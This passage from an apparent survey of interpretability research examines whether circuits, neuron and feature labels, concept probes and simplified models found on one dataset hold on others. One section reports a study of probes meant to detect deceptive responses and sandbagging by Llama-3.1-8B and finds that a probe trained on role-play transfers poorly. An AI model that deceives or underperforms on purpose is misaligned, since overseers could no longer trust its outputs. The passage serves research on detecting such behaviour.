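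The remaining disagreement is about what an explanation is for. An unused pathway is useful to someone who wants to control the network, because a swap can activate it, but irrelevant to someone who wants to know how the network handles ordinary inputs, which never activate it.

### Which circuit is it?

In the 2026 post series "Which Circuit is it?", a researcher writing as unruly abstractions tried to choose between rival circuits by adding further tests. The network had two hidden layers of two neurons each and had learned XOR. The researcher listed all its possible circuits, each defined by the neurons and connections it kept. Several different sets of neurons gave the right answer on all four inputs, and many of these sets were not subsets of one another.

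Testing on wider inputs only partly helped to tell the circuits apart. With random noise added to the inputs, every circuit disagreed with the full network at least some of the time, but it was still hard to choose between two of the leading circuits, 34 and 44. Circuit 44 appeared to follow the network's logits more closely around (0, 0), while circuit 34 agreed with more of the network's final answers. Replacing inputs such as (0, 1) with much larger ones such as (0, 10) didn't settle which circuit explained the network better.

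The researcher then trained a second network with almost no noise in its training inputs. Its circuits behaved very differently from one another away from the four original inputs, so wider tests did separate them. However, the best circuit depended on the test. Circuit 44 did better with noise, while circuit 47 did better on inputs further away. Some circuits did better on the task than the network they were supposed to explain. Training had hardly constrained this network's behaviour between the four inputs, so much of what the wider tests measured had little to do with how it computes XOR.

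Changing the networks' internal values gave somewhat clearer results. *Poking and Editing the Circuits* changed neurons shared by a circuit and the full network, and compared the effects on both. Circuit 34 followed the network slightly better than circuit 44 when the new values were in the normal range. With extreme values, most circuits passed, probably because the neurons had reached the limits of their output. The researcher also changed neurons outside each circuit, which shouldn't matter if the circuit is a complete explanation. Normal values had little effect, but extreme ones changed the network's behaviour enough for every circuit to fail.

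*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* found a clear winner using only the original four inputs. It swapped either a circuit or everything around it between runs on different inputs. Several circuits scored perfectly on whether the circuit could restore or destroy the right answer, but circuit 34 alone ranked first on whether the rest of the network could. However, the leading versions of circuit 34, which had the same neurons but different connections, tied.

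This is a single tiny network, and the researcher describes the lessons from the wider inputs as suggestive. But in any network, more inputs can eliminate an explanation only if it makes a wrong prediction on one of them, and $\{h_1, h_2\}$ and $\{h_3, h_4\}$ both give correct predictions on every XOR input. Choosing between explanations like these requires intervening on the network's internal state, and both explanations can pass those tests too.

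## Do circuits found on one kind of prompt hold on others?

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues trained transformers with mostly zero weights to make their circuits easier to read. To extract a circuit, they pruned the model with an optimiser that looks for the smallest set of nodes (single entries in the activation vectors) that can still do a task when all other nodes are ablated. In 2026, another researcher replicated the study and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits than ordinary ones and that these circuits look interpretable. But many of the circuits did not match what the model was doing.

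One task used prompts such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", where the correct next word is "her", the pronoun that matches the first name. During pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by outputting either the pronoun that matches the first name or the one that doesn't match the second. These rules give different answers only when both names have the same gender. With Rita and Mia, the first rule gives "her" and the second gives "him".

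The researcher pruned the same model 100 times, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data, and kept the circuits from the 77 runs that reached a low loss. All 77 circuits did well on opposite-gender prompts. On same-gender prompts, many gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero, so those circuits had picked up the rule about the second name. The full model gave it an average probability of 0.81 (counting only "him" and "her"), so it must have been using the first name.

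The narrow prompts explain why nobody would notice the wrong rule, but not how pruning could extract it from a model that follows the right one. An experiment with a nonsense task suggests that pruning can produce a circuit for a rule the model doesn't follow. The researcher looked for a circuit that outputs "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. There was no reason for the model to have learned this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. The nonsense circuit was larger, which is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still very few.

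Pruning also changed what individual components did. In the full model, one attention head attends from the end of the prompt to the name. In the pruned circuit for "he" and "she", the same head attends equally to every token. It still works because the only nodes it can still read respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. In the pruned circuit for the two-name task, one node's activation at the end of the prompt indicates the gender of the first name. In the full model, that activation doesn't depend on the first name at all.

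A researcher who works on decomposing networks' weights explained in a reply that ablating many nodes in a large network gives the search so many options that it can produce almost any result, by choosing which effects to leave uncancelled. Suppose that after a female name, six nodes add 4, −4, 3, −3, 2 and −2 to the logit for "when". These add up to zero in the full network, but if we ablate the three negative nodes, the total is 9, and the network seems to contain a circuit for predicting "when".

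The reply recommends ablating random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or subsets chosen by an adversary, instead of always ablating them all. The circuit then has to work whichever other nodes are running. In the example, the total would fall from 9 to 5 if the −4 node were left running, and to zero if all three negative nodes were. An adversary that could choose different ablations for each prompt might break even a genuine circuit by exploiting noise, so the reply suggests making it choose one set for a whole batch. This advice comes from work on a different method, and the reply doesn't report testing it on these circuits.

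Pruning can also exploit layer normalisation, which rescales the running sum before the model computes its output. Removing most nodes shrinks this sum, so the normalisation amplifies whatever remains, and a few weak contributions can determine the answer. When the researcher fixed the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger. They did better on same-gender prompts in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one.

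The replication used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. Its author now thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though they would have needed about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing "he" or "she". The results are therefore good evidence against searching for the smallest circuit that does a task, but they don't show that the original study's circuits are wrong or that weight-sparse training is a bad idea.

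### Three reasons for failure

A circuit that fails on new prompts may never have been the model's mechanism, as happened here. The model may also use different mechanisms for different prompts, so the circuit can be right for the prompts it was found on but irrelevant to others. Or the discovery method may be noisy, so that it would have returned a different circuit even from a second batch of the same kind of prompt.

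When a circuit fails on new prompts, we can partly tell why. If the circuit never reflected how the model does the task, its components will often behave differently in the circuit than in the full model. If the model uses different mechanisms for different prompts, a circuit found on the new prompts should work on those prompts and fail on the original ones. If the method for finding circuits is noisy, circuits from repeated runs on similar prompts will differ about as much as circuits from different kinds of prompt.

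### When fidelity prefers the worse circuit

Ordinary circuit searches can also favour circuits that suit the ablated network rather than the intact one. Geng and colleagues, who had compared edited versions of published circuits, also ran each of four automated discovery methods 30 times on each of 14 tasks. They then compared circuits of equal size from the same method. They used 100 prompts to measure each circuit's fidelity, or how close its output probabilities were to the model's. They used another 100 to measure how often it gave the same answer as the model or, on one task, a correct answer.

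In October 2026 they reported that the circuit with higher fidelity had worse held-out behaviour in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. These figures are for resample ablation on the four tasks that used pretrained language models. Scoring by logits or by the difference in probability between right and wrong answers gave similar results.

Most of these mistakes were small. The worse circuit scored only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points lower on average. Each of the 100 test prompts was run with three sets of replacement activations, so one point is about three answers in 300, and some of the reversals are probably chance. With zero ablation, the worse circuit had the better fidelity score in 38% to 44% of pairs, and for one method the average loss was nearly 12 points.

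Both sets of prompts came from the same tasks, so these figures don't measure transfer to new kinds of prompt. They do show that a search can find a better circuit and then reject it because of the score.

### Several mechanisms for one task

Rai and colleagues looked for separate mechanisms by rewriting four tasks in 32 ways that kept the rule the same. They changed the grammar, the number of people or objects, or the type of word. In one task, entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and then says what a particular box contains. They tested GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

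They found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts, then tested it on 200 held-out prompts of another variant of the same task. Write $C_i$ for the circuit found on variant $i$, $D_j$ for the test prompts of variant $j$, and $f$ for fidelity. The shortfall is

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

This compares the transferred circuit with the one found on variant $j$ itself, so a variant that is hard for every circuit doesn't count against the transfer. Rai and colleagues counted a failure only when the shortfall was larger than expected from sampling noise.

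| Task | Pairs tested | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | Transfer neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a name | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs in the last column are the best evidence for separate mechanisms, because each circuit works on its own variant and fails on the other. One-way transfer is harder to interpret, because one mechanism may include everything the other needs, or the two may only partly overlap. In Qwen, for example, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. About three quarters of the pairs involve entity binding, so the totals reflect that task more than circuits in general.

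Searching for circuits and testing them on more varied prompts doesn't necessarily reveal separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed equal numbers of prompts from two tasks and searched for a single circuit. The results for addition and entity binding in Llama were as follows.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Fidelity on addition | Fidelity on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
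| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture does well on both tasks, but it isn't a single mechanism for both. Of its connections, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. A circuit can therefore score well on varied prompts even if it merges several mechanisms.

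To separate them, Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before the search. They record which connections matter most for each prompt, cluster prompts with similar patterns, and find a circuit for each cluster. In all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, the two variants ended up mostly in different clusters. In four of these pairs, the circuits split clearly, each explaining a different variant, and a fifth pair showed a weaker split. Random groups produced a split in two of the seven pairs. For pairs outside these seven, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers also specified how many variants to look for, which nobody would know when studying a new task.

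Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, go further and trace a separate circuit for every prompt. Their method takes an attention head that attends to a particular token and splits the head's input into contributions from earlier components. It calculates which contributions would have to be removed for the head to stop attending to that token, adds them to the circuit, and repeats the process for any attention heads that produced them. The method needs only one ordinary run of the model, so the results don't depend on a choice of replacement activations.

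On the name task, the circuits formed clear clusters, which depended on the order of the names in GPT-2 small and on smaller changes of wording in Pythia-160M. Heads in different clusters also received different information, which Franco and colleagues interpret as different ways of identifying the right name. Miller and colleagues had also found that the published circuit's fidelity differed consistently with name order. When prompts were translated into several languages, the models reused many of the same components but often passed language-specific information between them, so circuits with the same components may work differently.

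The two groups of subject-verb agreement templates in GPT-2 small are almost completely separate, which also suggests that the model uses several mechanisms. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports that circuits depend on the template in the name task and the later-year task too, and in Pythia-160M as well as GPT-2. It concludes that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because people can phrase the task in countless ways. In one case, a circuit meant to promote plural verbs in one sentence promoted singular verbs when the researchers applied it to another.

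Sparse training does not clearly solve the problem. In Gao and colleagues' models, circuits for different templates overlapped more as the number of nonzero weights fell, but so did circuits for different tasks, by a comparable amount in one of the comparisons. The sparser models may be reusing the same few components for unrelated purposes.

### Different circuits, same computation

Most of the evidence about templates concerns overlap, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Overlap is a poor guide to whether circuits do the same thing. In Rai and colleagues' experiments, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way, and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer at all.

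*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether circuits that look different also behave differently. In its word-copying task, the model sees five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and the first five again, and should then predict the target. The researchers changed only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a control set that mixed the bands in natural proportions. Three samples for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

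In every model, circuits from the same word-frequency band overlapped more than circuits from different bands. The difference was statistically reliable, which at first suggests that the models treat rare and common words differently, but it was small. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands.

The researchers then tested the connections that appeared in only one band's circuits. They added these to the core of connections common to all five conditions and measured how much accuracy improved on each band. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 75.6 points on the band the connections came from and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the improvement on other bands was 81% to 97% of the improvement on the original band. Connections that seemed specific to rare words were therefore nearly as useful for common ones.

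Adding connections found in at least three of the five conditions also worked, closing at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the core and the full circuit in every model above 70 million parameters. The models probably have several routes for the same information, and the search picks among them somewhat arbitrarily. Interchange interventions support this. When the researchers copied activations between runs on different bands, the output followed the copied activation at least 94% of the time in the same models.

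A test that finds no difference might just be insensitive, so the researchers also trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue meant the model should copy from the prompt, and another meant it should answer from memory. Ablation showed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. In those six, the same tests found differences in the circuits' structure and behaviour, so the tests can detect separate mechanisms when they exist.

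The circuits weren't perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found on the rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on the more common ones, but only 71.7% in the other direction. The paper's explanation is that rare words gave larger circuits, which contain most of the connections in the smaller ones. This fits a replication on subject-verb agreement, where the circuits for rare words were not consistently larger and the asymmetry was mostly reversed. It is also a reason to be cautious about the 86 one-way pairs, although circuit size can't be the cause there because Rai and colleagues compared circuits of equal size.

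Measured transfer also depends on which connections the test leaves active. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit includes at least one. For the shared core, this raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Circuits could therefore appear to transfer because of connections they don't contain.

### How noisy is the search?

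Repeated searches often return different circuits even when the prompts haven't been reworded, so a change after rewording isn't necessarily informative. In the largest model of the copying study, only 21% to 27% of the connections in a band's circuits appeared in all three samples. The circuits still worked about equally well on one another's test prompts.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* traces the noise to individual prompts. Méloux and colleagues switched off each connection in GPT-2 small separately on each prompt of the name task and measured the effect exactly. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect. When they used the quick gradient-based estimates that most searches rely on, the standard deviation was often larger than the average effect. Whether a connection is included in the circuit can therefore depend on which prompts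 are sampled.

Méloux and colleagues also repeated the full search on 100 versions of each dataset, made by drawing prompts at random with replacement, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks. The average overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.56, compared with 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts. The two figures cover different sets of tasks, because they left subject-verb agreement out of the paraphrasing test. Both are much higher than the near-zero overlap between agreement templates, but that study compared circuits for single sentences, whereas Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which can hide differences between templates.

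Many of these circuits also reproduced the full model poorly. Those from resampled data gave a different answer from the model 44% of the time on average. Their instability is therefore weak evidence about whether good circuits would be stable. The circuits also depended on the method's settings. On the later-year task in the instruction-tuned Llama, two configurations had error rates of 0.19 and 0.20, but their circuits overlapped by only 0.086.

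Better estimates can remove some of this noise. The usual method, integrated gradients, changes the input from an altered prompt to the original in $K$ small steps. Let $a^k$ be an activation after $k$ steps and $g_k$ the gradient of the output with respect to it. *Demystifying Variance* compares the usual importance score with an alternative called conductance:

$$I_{\text{IG}} = \frac{a^K - a^0}{K} \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad\quad I_{\text{cond}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \left(a^{k+1} - a^k\right)$$

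Integrated gradients gives every step equal weight, whereas conductance weights each step by how much the activation changes during it. Suppose the activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 4, then stays at 1 in the second, where the gradient is 0. The activation has raised the output by 4, which is the value conductance gives, but integrated gradients gives 2.

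When several branches of a network simply add up, conductance always ranks them by the size of their effects, but *Demystifying Variance* proves that integrated gradients may not. In tests on four samples of 1,000 prompts per task, circuits based on conductance overlapped at least as much as those based on integrated gradients, and often more. The differences between templates remained, so this kind of noise doesn't explain them.

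### A circuit that carried over

One circuit found on a single template did hold on most others. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studies how Pythia-1b chooses between singular and plural verbs after phrases such as "The key to the cabinet". The circuit has 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons detect a plural subject, the head carries that information to the end of the phrase, and the other eight neurons raise or lower the probability of particular verb forms.

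To test it, they took pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, and copied the circuit's activations from one into the other. The rest of the network kept running normally. Let $G$ be the model's average preference for the original sentence's verb, measured as a difference in log probability. Sufficiency is how far the swap moves this preference, as a share of the change from replacing the subject itself:

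$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{G_{\text{original}} - G_{\text{swapped}}}{G_{\text{original}} - G_{\text{other}}}$$

On the original template, the preference was 3.48 for the original sentences and −3.48 for the others, a difference of 6.96. Swapping the circuit's activations moved the preference from 3.48 to −2.30, a change of 5.78, so sufficiency was 5.78 / 6.96, or 83%. The table shows how sufficiency changed with other sentences.

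| Sentences | Sufficiency |
|---|---|
| Original template | 83% |
| Subject followed by a subject relative clause | 89% |
| Subject followed by an object relative clause | 80% |
| Nothing between subject and verb | 78% |
| 80 examples from Wikipedia text | 82% |
| Original template with a longer phrase before the verb | 88% |
| Original template with an adverb before the verb | 42% |

Adding adjectives or an introductory phrase also made little difference, as did switching to nouns and verbs that the researchers hadn't used to find the circuit. Of six small changes to the original template, only the adverb broke the circuit, and the model still preferred the original verb after the swap. Yao and colleagues suggest that the eight neurons near the output may work only when the verb comes directly after a noun phrase. If so, the model has more than one mechanism and uses other neurons to choose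 a verb after an adverb, but nobody has looked for those neurons yet.

This test is less likely than pruning to produce an artificial circuit, because everything outside the circuit stays on. It doesn't show by itself that the rest of the network is irrelevant, so Yao and colleagues also ran the reverse test, keeping the circuit's activations and replacing those of the other neurons in the same blocks with activations from other sentences. The preference barely changed, even when the other sentence's subject had the opposite grammatical number.

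The circuit is only part of the mechanism. The researchers chose some of its neurons by hand and left out a second attention head that carries some of the same information. They also excluded the first layer's MLP because ablating it disrupted the model's predictions much more broadly.

The circuit is also specific to one stage of training. Pythia-1b was already 99% accurate on the task after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, but two other attention heads were mainly responsible at that point. The head in the final circuit took over by step 18,000, while accuracy stayed high. A circuit found in the early model would therefore not describe the main mechanism in the finished model, even on identical prompts.

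## Do labels for neurons, concepts and probes depend on the data used to find them?

Researchers often explain a neuron with a label, a short description of the inputs that activate it. They usually base the label on the inputs that activate the neuron most in some dataset, so the label can fail on new data, just as a circuit can.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of failure using the example of a neuron that activates on pets. The test set has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

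| Label | Share of activating pictures that fit the label (recall) | Share of pictures fitting the label that activate the neuron (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% |
| Pet | 100% | 100% |
| Animal | 100% | 50% |

The label "dog" is right but too narrow, because the neuron also activates on the cat. "Animal" is wrong, because the neuron doesn't activate on the bear, the monkey or the flamingo. If the test set contained only dogs, all three labels would score 100% on both measures.

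### A BERT neuron with three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through BERT and read the ten sentences from each collection that most activated a given neuron in the last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described historical events. Those from novels described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Other neurons also showed different patterns in different collections, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four.

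The annotators also read top sentences for random directions in BERT's activations, without knowing which were which. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the groups from neurons, 82% of the groups from random directions, and 14% of groups of ten random sentences. A clear theme in a neuron's top sentences is therefore no evidence that the neuron is special.

The explanation is that Quora questions and Wikipedia sentences occupy different regions of activation space. Suppose each activation has two numbers and the neuron is the first. The second is near 0 for Quora questions and near 10 for Wikipedia sentences. The top Quora question might be at (5, 0) and the top Wikipedia sentence at (5, 10). The neuron's value is 5 for both, but the two sentences are far apart and probably have little in common. The other top Quora questions are likely to be close to (5, 0), and BERT places similar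 sentences near one another, so these questions share a theme whether or not the neuron represents it. A linear classifier could tell the real datasets apart with high accuracy, so they do occupy separate regions.

Some directions did have a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Within a single collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, but if the collections were independent, chance would produce it less than once in ten million pairs.

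A label is right but too narrow if it describes a real trend that holds in only one collection. It is wrong if the theme comes only from a cluster of similar sentences, because the theme then doesn't get stronger along the neuron's direction. The top ten sentences look much the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them whether the label "song meanings" was too narrow or wrong.

### The same network explained with different pictures

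Explanations of image networks often rely on a probe dataset, a collection of pictures in which people have marked the objects. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) used two probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain the same network, which recognises 365 kinds of scene.

One method explains a network's answers by finding the labelled objects that best predict them. For hockey arenas, it chose grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when run on the ADE20k dataset, but plaything and road when run on Pascal. For cornfields, the Pascal explanation included tyres and dogs. The Pascal lists may predict the network's answers on Pascal pictures, but they misdescribe how it recognises a hockey arena or a cornfield.

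Another method labels each neuron with the object that best overlaps its strongest activations. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different labels from the two datasets. Neuron 239, for example, was labeled "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues considered whether such neurons respond to both objects, which would make each label right but too narrow, but found that a label from one dataset usually scored below the method's threshold on the other. This suggests that many of the labels are wrong, but doesn't prove it, because the score also falls when an object is rare. If a dataset has hardly any horses, even a perfect horse neuron's strongest activations must land on something else. An object's frequency can differ a lot between the two datasets. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k pictures.

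The third method trains a linear classifier for each concept and treats its weights as the concept's direction in the network. For 32 concepts, the classifiers worked well on both datasets, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. A classifier can therefore score well on one dataset without finding the direction the network uses. The study recommends choosing a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data.

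### Scoring labels on ordinary text

OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 in 2023 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each label by having GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations, then measuring how well the predictions correlated with the real activations. Each score used ten excerpts, five with the neuron's top activations and five chosen at random.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, retested 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8. They wrote new sentences containing words that fit each label, and searched a large corpus for other text that activated each neuron. On average, the labels were wrong about a third of the words they covered (precision 0.64) and missed half of what activated the neurons (recall 0.50). For example, a neuron labelled "years, specifically four-digit years" activated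 on 1959 but not on 2003.

Five random excerpts are too few to expose such errors. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and its label is "2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", about 0.5% of tests will include such an excerpt. In the rest, the label can get a perfect score.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested how the choice of inputs affects whether a score detects labels that are too broad. They took correct labels, doubled the number of inputs each one applied to by adding random inputs, and checked whether the score fell. When they sampled inputs uniformly, the correlation score fell for 99.9% of neurons. When half the sample came from the top activations, it fell for only 60%. Of the 18 scoring methods they tested, five reliably penalised both labels that were too broad and labels that were too narrow.

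Labels for sparse autoencoder features have a similar problem with weak activations. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) tested labels on examples from every tenth of a feature's activation range, together with text that didn't activate it. Labels written from the strongest activations excluded inactive text well, but missed more examples as activations got weaker. Most of these labels were right but too narrow, and a test on only the strongest activations would not have revealed this. Labels written from the whole range covered more examples, but some became too vague to mean much.

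A better label can be hard to write because a feature's weaker activations are often a mixture. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature that activates most strongly on text about nuclear weapons and more weakly on other text, including a sentence about sending troops to Afghanistan and Iraq. Another responds to the space shuttle Enterprise and, less strongly, to the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise.

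Newer methods use harder examples. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) labels vision neurons using both the images that activate them most and similar images that barely activate them, which discourages overly broad labels. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) bases its labels on top examples and examples from each quarter of the activation range. It then tests the labels on separate text, including passages where the feature is inactive but a similar feature is active.

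### Narrow labels and noisy scores

A label may do worse on a second dataset because the score is unreliable rather than because the label is too narrow. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) labelled and scored about 250 features in each of two language models, using web text, Wikipedia and computer code. One of their scores measures how well a second model can use the label to tell text that activates the feature from other text. In Pythia-160M, the average of this score looks stable, staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across four datasets.

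The scores of individual features were much less stable. When the researchers changed only the random draw of example texts, differences between features that persisted across draws explained 18% of the variation in this score in Pythia-160M and 7% in the larger Apertus-8B. The ten highest-scoring features on one draw were hardly more likely than chance to be in the top ten on another. Rankings also differed between the Pile and C4, which both consist of general web text, so specialised features can't fully explain the instability.

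### Features that miss part of their concept

A label can also be wrong because it is broader than the feature. A feature that activates only on harmful requests may be labeled "harmful requests" even if it does not activate on many of them.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this without labels. They gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature, asked for ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts also activated it. Most features activated on most of the new texts. But of 1,347 features in Gemma 2 2B whose labels had scored at least 0.9, 82 activated on half the new texts or fewer, and 23 activated on a fifth or fewer.

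Flaws in the generated texts don't seem to explain these failures. Human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it. The obvious label for these features is wrong because it predicts activations that don't occur. A correct label would have to be narrower, but people will struggle to write one if they can't tell the two groups of text apart. Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity was lower in autoencoders with more features, so this problem may be more common in larger autoencoders.

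### Simplified networks on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers sometimes simplify a network before they interpret it, and the simplification can depend on the data too. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To choose the right closing bracket, the model has to find the matching opening bracket, which may be far back in the string.

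An attention head compares a vector at the current position with vectors at earlier positions. The researchers collected these vectors from 1,000 training strings, found the few directions that best captured them, and discarded the rest. With 4 of the 32 dimensions, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably from the original's.

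The simplified vectors seem to preserve whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, but blur the exact depth. The head therefore tends to attend to a bracket that is an even number of levels away from the right one. The simplification keeps directions that the network uses, and these are enough for familiar patterns, but the network also needs other directions for unfamiliar ones.

Another simplification had the opposite problem. The researchers made the head attend only to its highest-scoring position, a change that doesn't depend on any data. The simplified model matched the original on new patterns of familiar depth. On deeper nesting, the original was about 75% accurate and the simplified model did slightly better. It was therefore wrong as an account of how the original handles deep nesting, because it succeeded in some cases where the original failed.

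Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in models trained to complete Java code. When they simplified one head that helps copy words from earlier in a function, the prediction for a repeated word stayed the same 75% of the time in Java, but as little as 61% in languages the model hadn't seen. They found no clear gap on more deeply nested Java code, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

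### Deception probes outside role-play

Researchers usually label a probe with the property they wanted it to detect. But a linear probe can fit so many labellings that it may learn a different property that happens to separate the training examples. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish deceptive from honest responses in role-play scenarios, then tested it on three other datasets. They measured how often the probe ranked a random deceptive response above a random honest one, where guessing gives 0.5.

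The role-play probe scored 0.874 on one dataset about insider trading, 0.706 on another, and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). Probes trained on the three test datasets scored between 0.869 and 0.950, even when restricted to the 100 main directions of variation in the role-play activations. Those directions therefore contained the information, but the role-play probe had learned a combination of them that didn't generalize to the test datasets.

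Yoo and Skapars next trained probes on the same role-play data using only some of the 100 directions. In one version, they chose the directions using labelled test examples. In another, a language model read the role-play responses with the highest and lowest values along each direction, described the contrast, and rated how well it would generalise.

| Test dataset | All directions | 19 directions chosen from descriptions | Directions chosen using test labels |
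|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading (harder dataset) | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The last column isn't a fair estimate of performance on new data, because the directions were chosen using examples from the test dataset. But it does show that a probe trained on role-play data can do much better if it ignores the right directions. The directions that contributed most to the original probe transferred no better than the full probe, and their descriptions suggested that they mostly tracked surface features of the role-play scenarios. "Deception" is therefore the wrong label for what the original probe measures, even if "deception in these role-plays" fairly describes what it can detect.

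The middle column is some evidence for labels based on extreme examples. The descriptions came entirely from role-play data, yet they helped identify directions that worked elsewhere. The improvement was large for insider trading but small for sandbagging, and the study covers only one model and one training dataset.

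## Which measures charge an explanation for the inputs it leaves out?

A narrow explanation can be almost perfect on the inputs it covers and still account for very little of what a network does. To see how little, we need a score for the whole operating distribution. If an explanation has coverage $c$, and the average score is $s_{\text{in}}$ on the inputs it covers and $s_{\text{out}}$ on the rest, then

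$$S = c\,s_{\text{in}} + (1-c)\,s_{\text{out}}$$

This is true of any score that averages over inputs. Loss recovered is a ratio of averages, so each token's weight is its share of the loss gap. If zeroing the activations raises the loss on covered tokens only half as much as on the others, covered tokens that make up 3% of the text determine only about 1.5% of the score.

### What runs on the other inputs?

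An explanation makes no predictions for the inputs it doesn't cover, so someone has to choose a fallback for them. For example, an explanation that covers 3% of inputs with 98% fidelity needs a fallback for the other 97%.

| Fallback on the other 97% | Full score | Score of the fallback alone |
|---|---|---|
| A baseline that scores zero | 2.9% | 0% |
| A crude baseline that is right 40% of the time | 41.7% | 40% |
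| The original network | 99.9% | 100% |

With the original network as the fallback, 99.9% looks excellent, but an explanation that covered nothing would score 100%. The 99.9% is therefore vacuous.

Subtracting the fallback's own score gets rid of the uncovered inputs. If the fallback would have scored $b_{\text{in}}$ on the covered inputs, the explanation's contribution is

$$S - S_{\text{fallback}} = c\,(s_{\text{in}} - b_{\text{in}})$$

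In the table, this comes to 2.9, 1.7 and −0.06 points. The contribution can never exceed the coverage, but its size still depends on the choice of baseline.

Few published measures take coverage into account. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri et al., 2025) sorts the measures proposed in 362 papers on explainable AI into 41 groups. Eighteen groups directly measure fidelity and two measure coverage. The review's website lists eight papers that proposed a version of input coverage, the share of inputs for which a method gives a valid explanation. The definition of "valid" varies. For instance, a rule must apply to the input, while an explanation made of examples must include one that is close enough to the input.

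### Rules with a stated scope

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, distinguished how often people think they can predict a model (coverage) from how accurate their predictions are (precision). Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, then built a search method around the same two quantities. An anchor is a rule such as "if the review contains 'not' and 'bad', the model will call it positive". Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the input whose prediction we want to explain, and $D$ a distribution of altered copies of $x$. For a rule $A$,

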